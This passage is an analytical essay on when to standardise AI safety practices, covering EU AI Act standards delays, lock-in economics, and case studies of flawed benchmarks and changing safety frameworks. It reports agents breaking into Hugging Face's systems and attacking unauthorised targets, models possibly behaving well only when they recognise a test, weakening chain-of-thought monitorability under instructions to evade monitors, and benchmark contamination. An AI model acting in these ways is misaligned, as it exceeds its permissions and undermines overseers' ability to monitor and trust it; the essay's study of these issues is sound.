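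Skipping the vote also removes the usual opportunity to correct the text. The committee would hold comments from a successful enquiry for the next version, which it would start preparing straight after publication. The standards bodies could therefore publish a test method even after a reviewer had pointed out a mistake in it. If the Commission then cited the standard, following the faulty method would give a presumption of conformity until a corrected version replaced it. The Commission's review is the main protection against this, if it catches the mistake.

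The small group also gave fewer people control over the wording. CEN-CENELEC argued that the open enquiry kept the process inclusive, and pointed to unusually wide participation in the committee since 2021. But people outside the process already had concerns. The complainant in a European Ombudsman case had asked the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21.

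Parliament and the Council then postponed the duties themselves through the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

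The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. The postponement also has a lasting effect, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

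The Commission could have tried common specifications instead. Late delivery probably met the first condition in Article 41 for most subjects once the August 2026 deadline had passed. The second condition was harder to meet because several drafts were advancing, so the Commission could still expect to cite standards within a reasonable period. The Omnibus's recitals list common specifications, along with standards and guidance, among the forms of support that were late.

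The Omnibus also adds to the standards bodies' work by requiring the Commission to request further documents to help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. Legislators want these documents to build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, so the standards bodies cannot complete most of the work until they finish the current drafts.

### Status of the requested standards

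The committee had published 18 documents by September 2026 and had 35 more in development, according to a factsheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Few of the published documents answer the Commission's request.

| Requested subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286, published July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228, submitted for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1, submitted for enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
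| Data governance and quality | Technical report published in 2024, no standard |
| Conformity assessment | Technical report published in 2024, no standard |
| Transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No standard from the committee |

The technical reports create no presumption. ETSI's European Standard on AI cybersecurity is also separate from this request, which went to CEN and CENELEC.

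EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the others may take. It entered enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, and was published nine months later. CEN's later catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal approval vote that closed in June, which suggests that it did not take the new shortcut.

At the same pace, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging draft would appear around the end of February 2027, after the target date. Skipping the vote could save some time, but the catalogue lists the logging standard for publication on 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months for the Commission to review it and for companies to apply it before December 2027.

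### Explanations for the delay

Immature science probably explains part of the delay. A committee needs agreed metrics and methods to specify a test of accuracy or robustness, and researchers are still working these out for many AI systems. The only requested standard published so far describes how a company should organise its work, which requires no new measurement method.

But the logging draft was also late. Its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for the enquiry, which began more than 15 months later. Software engineers have recorded system events for decades, so unsolved research problems are unlikely to explain most of that delay.

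Slow committee work is a better explanation for the delay. The Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that drafting was taking longer than expected and that experts were struggling to agree on scope. The standards bodies also decided to hand six drafts to a small group, which suggests they saw the usual way of drafting as an obstacle.

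The committee was not especially slow for formal standards work. EN 18286 appeared 38 months after the Commission's request, while the ISO and IEC rules allow about 44 months for an ordinary international standard. ETSI produced its cybersecurity standard much faster, but it started from the UK code.

The original timetable allowed only 23 months and began before the law was settled. The EU published the final Act in July 2024, 14 months after the request, so experts spent more than half the available time preparing standards for requirements that could still change or had only just stopped changing. That left nine months until the deadline.

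The timetable is therefore the best-supported explanation for the missed dates, though slow drafting made the problem worse. The August 2026 date might have been postponed even if the standards had been finished, because member states were also late setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. The Omnibus's recitals cite both delays as reasons for the postponement.

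The standards on accuracy and robustness, once published, should give better evidence of whether the science was too immature to standardise. If they specify metrics and test methods that different laboratories can reproduce, the committee mainly needed more time. If they only require companies to choose a suitable method and document it, the research was probably not ready, and a longer deadline alone would not have fixed that.

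## The costs of standardising too early and too late

A committee that waits for better research leaves developers, customers and regulators without a common practice. If it doesn't wait, it may lock users into a poor one. Economists have studied lock-in since the 1980s. Most of their examples are machines and consumer products rather than safety tests, but their models help explain what makes a poor choice last.

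### How a poor choice can spread

Lock-in often starts with increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable to each new user as more people adopt it. Safety tests can have this property, because every laboratory that uses a test adds results for others to compare with, and may find faults in the software or train people to run it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed that under increasing returns a market can settle on an inferior technology even when every user chooses rationally.

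Arthur's 1989 paper includes a numerical example, which the economic historian Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*. Applied to testing, the example would describe laboratories choosing one after another between tests A and B, where the value of each test depends on how many laboratories have already adopted it.

| Earlier adopters of the test | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of test A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
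| Value of test B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first laboratory chooses A, because A is worth 10 to it and B only 4. That makes A slightly more attractive to the next laboratory, while the value of B stays the same, so every later laboratory chooses A too. If the values rise evenly between the columns, 100 laboratories get a total of 1,495 from A, when they would have got 1,885 from B.

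No laboratory could have done better by being the only one to choose B. Someone would have had to compensate B's early adopters, because B's total overtakes A's only when the 62nd laboratory joins. In AI safety, A might be a multiple-choice test that anyone can run today, and B a realistic test of agents that works poorly until many laboratories have shared their tools.

Chance can also decide the outcome. In another version of the model, some users prefer A, others prefer B, and neither is better overall. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A. Which technology gets that lead depends on who happens to choose first.

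### The typewriter keyboard

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traced the layout to a typewriter from the 1860s and 1870s whose metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Its inventor, Christopher Sholes, rearranged the keys to reduce the jams.

Later designs avoided the problem, and some had a layout that David considers more sensible, with a middle row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was converging on QWERTY. Its head start had been small, as there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the beginning of the 1880s.

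David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which instructors taught on QWERTY keyboards from the start, and to three conditions that made the choice hard to reverse. AI testing could plausibly meet all three conditions.

| Condition | Typewriters | Possible equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system have to match | A typist's training had to match the keyboard | Auditors' skills and testing software have to match the test |
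| The system becomes cheaper to use as it spreads | Employers bought the machines that typists knew, and typists learned the layout that employers had | Wider use brings cheaper tools and more results to compare |
| Some investments are hard to reverse | Typists could not easily retrain | Auditors cannot easily replace their experience or their past results |

Typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers, who could change a keyboard cheaply, adapted their machines to the typists. Similarly, an AI developer might be able to change its testing code in a day, but auditors, contracts and records would still be tied to the old test.

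Employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skills to another company. David points out that the US Navy, not a typical employer, experimented with retraining typists. In AI safety, a public institute may similarly have to pay for trials of a new test if no single company would get enough of the benefit.

### Why users may wait for one another

Two firms that use the same safety test can stay with it after a better one becomes available, even if both would like to change. Each benefits from using the same test as the other, because customers can then compare their results. The table gives hypothetical yearly benefits, with Firm 1's first.

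| | Firm 2 keeps the old test | Firm 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 keeps the old test | 5, 5 | 4, 2 |
| Firm 1 switches | 2, 4 | 8, 8 |

If both firms are using the old test, a firm that switches alone would reduce its benefit from 5 to 2. Once both have switched, neither wants to go back.

Now suppose they must decide at the same time, and each sees a 40 per cent chance that the other will switch. Switching is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 on average, while staying is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6. Both stay and get 5, although each would have got 8 if both had switched. They would have switched if each had put the chance above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

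In a 1985 paper on compatibility, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner traced this kind of trap to incomplete information. If each firm knows that the other would also benefit, one can switch first and rely on the other to follow, because 8 is better than 4. But if Firm 1 is unsure whether Firm 2 likes the new test, it may not risk switching.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers transitions that have to be gradual, in which early adopters bear most of the losses from incompatibility. In the example above, if Firm 2 switched a year after Firm 1, Firm 1 would lose 3 during that year and Firm 2 only 1, so each would rather go second. Farrell and Saloner call the result excess inertia.

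They also describe the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which a new standard succeeds too easily because its adopters ignore the harm to existing users. A laboratory with ten years of results from an old test could no longer compare them with anyone else's if the rest of the field switched to a new one.

Committees can help because their members negotiate before making an irreversible choice. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) contrasts this with a market in which one firm commits itself and the others follow. In a committee, two firms could agree to switch standards on the same day, so a formal standard can end lock-in as well as cause it.

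Users can also run two systems side by side, as *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes. For an AI test, this might mean running the old and new versions on the same models for a year. It would cost more, but evaluators could then relate new scores to old ones.

### The dispute over evidence

In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reject the usual account of the keyboard, having found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak, a rival layout. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak recovered its cost within ten days of full-time work. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind the claims for Dvorak were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most.

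They also object to the theory. In Arthur's example, a company that owned test B could offer it below cost to the first users and recover the money later. More generally, people who can see that a better option exists have a reason to bring it about. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, therefore separate three situations that they think other economists confuse:

- An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a committee picks one of two equally good tests.
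- The choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- A better option was feasible and people had enough information to recognise it, but they failed to take it.

They count only the last of these as an avoidable error, and consider it very difficult to prove that one has occurred. Hossain and Morgan's laboratory experiments, published in 2009, also found no example of people staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post on the dispute.

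Puffert replies that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation for QWERTY's early success, that independent instructors taught touch typing on it. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that any did at the time. Puffert adds that lock-in can happen before anyone knows how good the alternatives are, in which case foresight cannot prevent it.

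The evidence for costly lock-in in private markets is therefore weak, and the keyboard is a poor basis for predictions about AI standards. But the main remedy Liebowitz and Margolis describe may not work for safety tests, because it relies on an owner who expects to profit from the better option. A test that a public institute publishes for free has no such owner. Standards with legal force also operate partly outside the market, where Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concede that less is known about lock-in.

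The distinction between avoidable and unavoidable errors helps committees decide when to standardise. A committee that picks the best test available has not made an avoidable error just because someone later invents a better one. But if an inexpensive comparison between laboratories would have revealed a flaw in the test and the committee did not wait for it, the error was avoidable.

A model by the economist Robin Cowan, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, shows why competing technologies may not be compared without public support. Each trial of a technology improves it and reveals more about its merits. Users tend to choose what they already know, so they may never find out that a neglected alternative was better. A planner who valued that information could try the alternative. Pre-standardisation research can likewise try test methods that no company has a commercial reason to try.

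### How a safety standard could preserve a weak test

NIST warned in its 2024 plan about standards that "get ahead of the underpinning science and engineering" and may even be incoherent. It extended the warning to related tools such as benchmarks and datasets. It still listed testing methods among the topics that urgently needed standards and were ready for them, though it noted that some topics in this group needed further study.

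An unhelpful standard does little damage if everyone ignores it, but a weak test with enough backing to spread is more dangerous. Four mechanisms could keep such a test in use. They are inferences from the economic models and from how standards work, because nobody appears to have measured lock-in in AI safety testing.

The people trained to run a test, and the tools built for it, are the closest parallel to the trained typists. In an essay on technical safety standards, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung expect consistent standards to produce specialists who can take their skills from one organisation to another. These specialists make a standard cheaper to apply, but they also have a reason to defend it. If 500 auditors each needed two weeks of training for a new test, switching would take 1,000 weeks of training before anyone used the test. Some of those auditors would probably sit on the committee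 that decides whether to revise the standard.

Legal protection tied to a standard could discourage companies from using better tests. Suppose a company follows a harmonised standard and therefore benefits from a presumption of conformity. If its engineers discover a better test, running it costs extra and brings no further presumption. The new test might also reveal a fault that the approved one missed, and a claimant could later use that finding in court. The company may therefore face less legal risk if it doesn't run the new test.

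Negligence law has the opposite effect, since under the *T. J. Hooper* ruling, following common practice is not always enough to avoid liability. Which effect is stronger will depend on how much protection a particular law gives for complying with a standard.

A pass mark can also move effort away from the risk and towards the score. Consider a developer whose model scores 90 on an approved test of refusals, where the pass mark is 95. The developer can afford one of two measures:

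| Measure | Score afterwards | Real misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring of user accounts | 90 | 30 per cent |
| More training on requests like those in the test | 97 | 5 per cent |

Account monitoring would prevent six times as much misuse as the training, but the developer has to spend the money on the training to meet the standard.

As a partial remedy, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that standards should have several layers, including a requirement that organisations make extensive good-faith efforts to find and fix safety problems. A company could not then treat its system as safe just because it had completed a checklist. The researchers also want each standard to state how far it reduces worst-case risk. But auditors can check a score more easily than they can judge good faith, so companies may still concentrate on the score.

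Research may also concentrate on the approved method. Companies will pay for work that helps them pass the official test, and researchers will have more data on it than on its rivals. As in Cowan's model, the official test may then look better simply because researchers know more about it. This effect could be weaker than the others, because a widely used test also attracts critics. For an academic, showing that an official safety test is invalid is a more important result than criticising an obscure benchmark.

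### The costs of waiting

While a standards committee waits, people can suffer harm that developers already know how to prevent. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

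Child safety and image-based abuse are the clearest case against waiting to standardise. Bengio and colleagues consider the science comparatively mature, and see the main constraints as standardisation, adoption and the need for safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Known measures include filtering abuse material out of training data and attaching information about an image's origin to the file. Developers in this area who wait for a complete science of AI safety delay measures that do not depend on it.

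The statement is weaker evidence for standardising other practices. It calls AI auditing "developing but still immature" and describes how developers improve on, game and saturate new benchmarks. Its companion report on agents also finds that practices vary in maturity. Some come with interoperable tools that would make shared standards easier, while those for multi-agent systems are still being researched. The claim about preventable incidents also does not show that a standard would have prevented them, because developers might have ignored a voluntary one.

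Competition is another reason not to wait. Cihon made this argument in a 2019 white paper for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and *Supporting global coordination in AI development* summarises it. Developers racing to build advanced systems may spend too little on safety, and governments may regulate too little for fear of falling behind. International standards could support trust between them and encourage laboratories to share information about dangers.

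As in the example of the two firms, each developer may be willing to spend an extra month on testing if its rival does too, but not if the rival would use the month to release a product first. A common standard could reassure both if each can check whether the other complies. O'Keefe and colleagues add that in the United States, special antitrust protections make genuine standard-setting a less risky way for competitors to work together on safety.

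Until a standard exists, companies also write their own rules, so a new developer may have to work out what several safety frameworks mean and which parts apply to it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a standard turns varied, loosely described practices into precise ones that are cheaper to adopt. A standard would also let customers compare suppliers without learning each company's vocabulary.

Postponing a formal standard does not necessarily prevent lock-in. In David's account, competition, rather than a committee or legislator, drove the typewriter industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system", QWERTY. If committees stay out of AI testing, laboratories may converge on whichever test a large developer or evaluator released first. A committee that starts early can at least compare the options before people have invested in one of them.

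When legislation arrives before the standards do, as it did in Europe, companies have to guess what a regulator will accept. O'Keefe and colleagues, writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, worried that lawmakers would overlook good safety practices if nobody had refined them into standards in time. They called for early investment because standards bodies take years to develop the necessary capacity. They also argued that committees can usually update a standard faster than legislators can change a regulation. An early standard may therefore carry less risk of lock-in than a test written into law.

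They also acknowledge that industry could capture the standard-setting process, and that the process favours uniformity over experimentation. Many standards cost hundreds of dollars to read, which makes outside criticism harder, and developing a standard is too expensive to be worthwhile for every good practice.

### What an early standard can achieve

Even a timely standard may have little effect on the most advanced developers. In a comment on the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues, Cihon noted that standards mainly spread good practices from the organisations that invented them to everyone else. They raise the minimum level of safety but rarely change what the leaders do. An early standard is therefore less useful when the main risk comes from a new capability that only one or two companies have.

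Models behind the frontier can still pose serious risks. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. An ordinary international standard can take about 44 months to develop. If a committee began work only when a dangerous capability appeared at the frontier, open-weight models could have had the same capability for more than two and a half years before the standard came out. To publish before these models catch up, the committee would have to start earlier or produce a type of document that takes less time.

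Disagreement among experts often delays standards, but it does not have to prevent a strict one. If a committee cannot agree on any way to show that a certain kind of system is safe, it can write the standard so that no such system can comply. Where the law makes the standard compulsory, developers must then keep those systems off the market. This puts the burden of uncertainty on developers rather than the public, and gives developers a reason to pay for research into a convincing test.

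The approach works best when experts agree that a system is too unpredictable to assess. It is less promising when they disagree about whether the system is dangerous, because companies whose products would fail can oppose the text. Committees may then settle for loose wording, such as ETSI's requirement for "appropriate" testing. Leaving a compliance route out of a standard would also be a weaker barrier under the AI Act, because a company can show compliance without using a harmonised standard.

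### An illustrative model of timing

A simple model can bring these costs together. It is only illustrative, and none of its numbers come from data. A committee should standardise now if

(1 − g)bw > qhr

The left side is the benefit that users lose if the committee waits:

- b is the yearly benefit of a common practice
- g is the share of that benefit that guidance already provides
- w is the number of years the committee would wait.

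The right side is the expected cost of lock-in:

- q is the chance that the practice is wrong
- h is the yearly harm if users have to keep following a wrong practice
- r is the number of extra years it takes to revise a standard.

Suppose b = 10, w = 2, q = 0.5 and h = 20. The best choice then depends on guidance and the speed of revision.

| Situation | g | r | Benefit lost by waiting | Expected cost of lock-in | Better choice |
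|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, slow revision | 0 | 3 | 20 | 30 | Wait |
| No guidance, fast revision | 0 | 1 | 20 | 10 | Standardise now |
| Effective guidance, fast revision | 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 10 | Use guidance |

The practice is equally likely to be wrong in the first two situations, but the committee can accept that risk in the second because it could correct a mistake two years sooner. A standards body that makes revision faster can therefore standardise practices that are less certain. In the third situation, the committee could revise a standard just as quickly, but a standard would add little to what guidance already provides. When revision is fast, guidance is the better choice if it supplies more than half of the benefit.

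That condition may be hard to meet. Only 12 of the 20 companies that had promised a safety framework had published one by December 2025. If guidance reached the same share of companies and worked perfectly for them, g would be 0.6. Guidance would still be better, because waiting would lose 8 and standardising now would lose 10. If guidance achieved only half its potential benefit at those companies, g would fall to 0.3, the loss from waiting would rise to 14, and the committee should standardise.

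The model assumes that waiting removes the risk of error, which is true only if someone does the necessary research. If nobody studies the practice in the meantime, waiting saves nothing. If two years of research reduce the chance of a wrong practice in the first situation from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected cost of lock-in falls from 30 to 18. Waiting then saves 12 but still costs 20, so the committee should instead standardise immediately.

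Another simplification is that users get the full benefit of a common practice even when it is wrong. This is reasonable for some benefits, such as comparing results, but less so for safety. If a wrong practice brought no benefit, the left side would have to be multiplied by 1 − q. In the second situation, it would fall from 20 to 10, and the two sides would be equal. The model also does not include the harm that mistaken guidance can do.

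The time needed for drafting is missing too. By the final vote, the practice may be outdated, but researchers may also have found its faults. The harm from a wrong practice is also unlikely to stay constant, since it could grow as more auditors learn the test and more laws refer to it.

Adding up benefits and harms also hides who receives them. A standard might save companies money on compliance while leaving the public exposed to a risk that the approved test misses. Averages are also unreliable when the possible harms include a rare catastrophe, because a small error in the catastrophe's estimated probability could change the conclusion.

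Finally, a committee can standardise parts of a practice at different times. It could require evaluators to report their prompts, settings and number of runs, which is useful under almost any test and unlikely to do much harm, and leave the choice of test and the pass mark to guidance until laboratories have compared the alternatives. Each part would have its own values in the model, and some parts could be ready years before others.

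## AI safety practices that changed within a few years

Since 2023, AI developers and testers have revised or abandoned several practices that once looked sound. These cases allow a rough check on the worry about lock-in. One can estimate what a standard would have locked in if a committee had started writing it when each practice was new, then compare that with what people learned later. This has to be estimated because no committee tried it.

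### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each task comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests the model has not seen to check that the problem is gone and everything else still works.

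OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its safety framework, as one measure of whether a model can act autonomously, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. It then had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one of them saw a serious fault. This removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

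OpenAI's GPT-4o had a best score of 16 per cent on the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent on the new one. Some of the difference came from an easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the faulty tasks had made the original benchmark underestimate the model's ability.

A committee seeking a test of programming ability in August 2024 would have had good reasons to choose this one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was "confident" that only 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were flawed.

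By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 per cent of those tasks.

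| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular solution | 35.5% | The tests call a function by a name that the task never mentions |
| Tests check for extra work | 18.8% | The original fix solved three problems, but the task describes only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI audited only tasks that a model had trouble solving, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. If no model could pass those tasks legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models were already scoring 81 per cent.

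Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. These results prove that the models had been exposed to the material, but don't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI had warned of the risk at the launch because the tasks came from public websites.

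OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed". An ordinary international standard begun in August 2024 could have taken until about April 2028. The committee would have learned of the faults less than halfway through drafting, so in this case the slow process would have prevented the standard from locking in the benchmark. A publicly available specification finished within a year would have come out six months before the audit and could have stayed in force until 2031.

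### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented it as a harder test with code that models had not yet seen. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the second audit. An automatic filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision, while five engineers independently reviewed each one. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). The true figure could be higher, because nobody reviewed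 the 445 tasks the filter passed.

Some of the faults made scores too high. The engineers found that in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the main problem was tests that accepted incomplete work. The top score corresponds to about 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks only 531 were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, possibly through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

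OpenAI could reverse its advice in five months because it needed nobody else's agreement, but other organisations had already invested in the test. The Center for AI Safety had released its own copy of the dataset and repaired some of the testing software, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This is the same kind of investment as training hundreds of auditors, though much smaller. A standard that named SWE-bench Pro would have led to more such investment, whereas one that required evaluators to audit whatever tasks they use would have remained useful after both benchmarks failed.

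### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13 per cent for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 per cent, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

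The last score comes from a different set of problems because Epoch AI had found far more errors than it expected. It originally estimated that 7 per cent of all FrontierMath problems were faulty. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). A May 2026 notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* then reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final count from June, when Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42 per cent. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed 7, which left 43 problems, two of them public.

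Errors do not explain most of the rise. Even if no model could get credit for any of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, a score of 5 per cent on the original 50 would be only about 8 per cent on the 31 sound ones.

However, the faulty problems could have made a threshold useless. Suppose a committee had decided in 2025 that a developer must add safeguards once its model scores 70 per cent on the original Tier 4. If the faulty problems were unsolvable, a model that solved every sound problem would have scored only 62 per cent and never triggered the requirement.

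Test settings also became outdated. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. In February 2026, Epoch AI also upgraded the tools and limits for its SWE-bench Verified runs, and scores improved significantly. If a standard had fixed the earlier settings, test results would have understated what newer models could do.

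Epoch AI's next benchmark doesn't use an answer key, so errors in a key can no longer make the scores wrong. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems that a model must prove or disprove. Each problem is written in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof, though someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly.

### How far the lesson applies to safety tests

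All three benchmarks measure capability, and safety decisions depend partly on such measures. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, so a developer might leave out safeguards that the model needs. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which can waste effort but is usually the safer error.

Tests of safe behaviour are probably even more likely than programming tasks to have hidden faults. The programming tasks still had faults after three rounds of review. Judging whether an agent behaved acceptably is harder than checking whether a program works, and even the Network's annotators disagreed about it.

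Saturation is less of a problem for safety tests than for capability tests. Even if every current model refuses a set of dangerous requests, testers can reuse the set to detect a later model that refuses fewer of them, much as car makers repeat crash tests that their cars already pass.

A model reached the best possible score on one recent safety test almost at once. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible hacking task attacks targets it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This may be a real improvement, but OpenAI both designed the test and trained the model, and a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would get the same result. A standard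 could keep the test as a minimum requirement, as long as it did not treat a score of zero as proof of safety.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gave developers a new opportunity to have a person or a program check the reasoning for signs of planned misbehaviour. They considered the opportunity fragile because the written text may not reflect how a model reaches its decisions, and later changes in training or design could make it less informative. They recommended that developers keep measuring how useful the reasoning is to a monitor.

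Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It attributed this to the model's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. The model still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. In the tests, the model was told to evade monitoring, so the results show what it can do when asked, not how often it hides anything in normal use.

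An early standard that accepted monitoring of written reasoning as a sufficient safeguard would have let developers keep complying while the safeguard grew weaker. If the standard had instead required them to measure how well monitoring works on each new model, the decline would have counted against Astra in the assessment. OpenAI checks actions as well as reasoning, as the US agencies' October 2026 practices recommend.

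### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. With 15 trillion training tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, while one with 405 billion parameters needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

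Training compute is fairly reproducible but has limited validity as a measure of capability. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and the result does not depend on prompts or graders. More compute has generally produced more capable models. But better algorithms and data reduce the amount needed for a given capability, a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, and a trained model can do better by using more computation on each answer. If the compute needed for a particular capability halved every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations at the start would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years, an eighth of the threshold.

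Legislators foresaw this, so Article 51 of the Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can also add indicators, or designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering factors such as its abilities and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

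Little scientific evidence supports any exact threshold for training compute, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU AI Act's figure. This uncertainty would be a strong reason to keep the number out of an ordinary standard, where changing it might require another round of ballots. It is a weaker objection to the Act, because the Commission can correct a wrong figure there more easily, provided that it reviews the figure.

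### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company pledged to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. In December 2025, METR still counted Anthropic among the eight developers whose policies included conditions for halting development.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge in its earlier form. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on risk reports and published safety plans.

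One reading is that Anthropic learned from experience. It wrote the first policy before anyone had tried to run such a system, and the policy tied a drastic step to tests that often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. A pause by one company might also do little for safety if less careful rivals continued. Outsiders could learn more from regular risk reports than from a promise that never takes effect.

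The other interpretation is that competition weakened the commitment. A model is equally dangerous whether or not a rival is close behind. A pledge to pause also matters most when the developer has the most to lose by pausing, which is when a rival is close behind.

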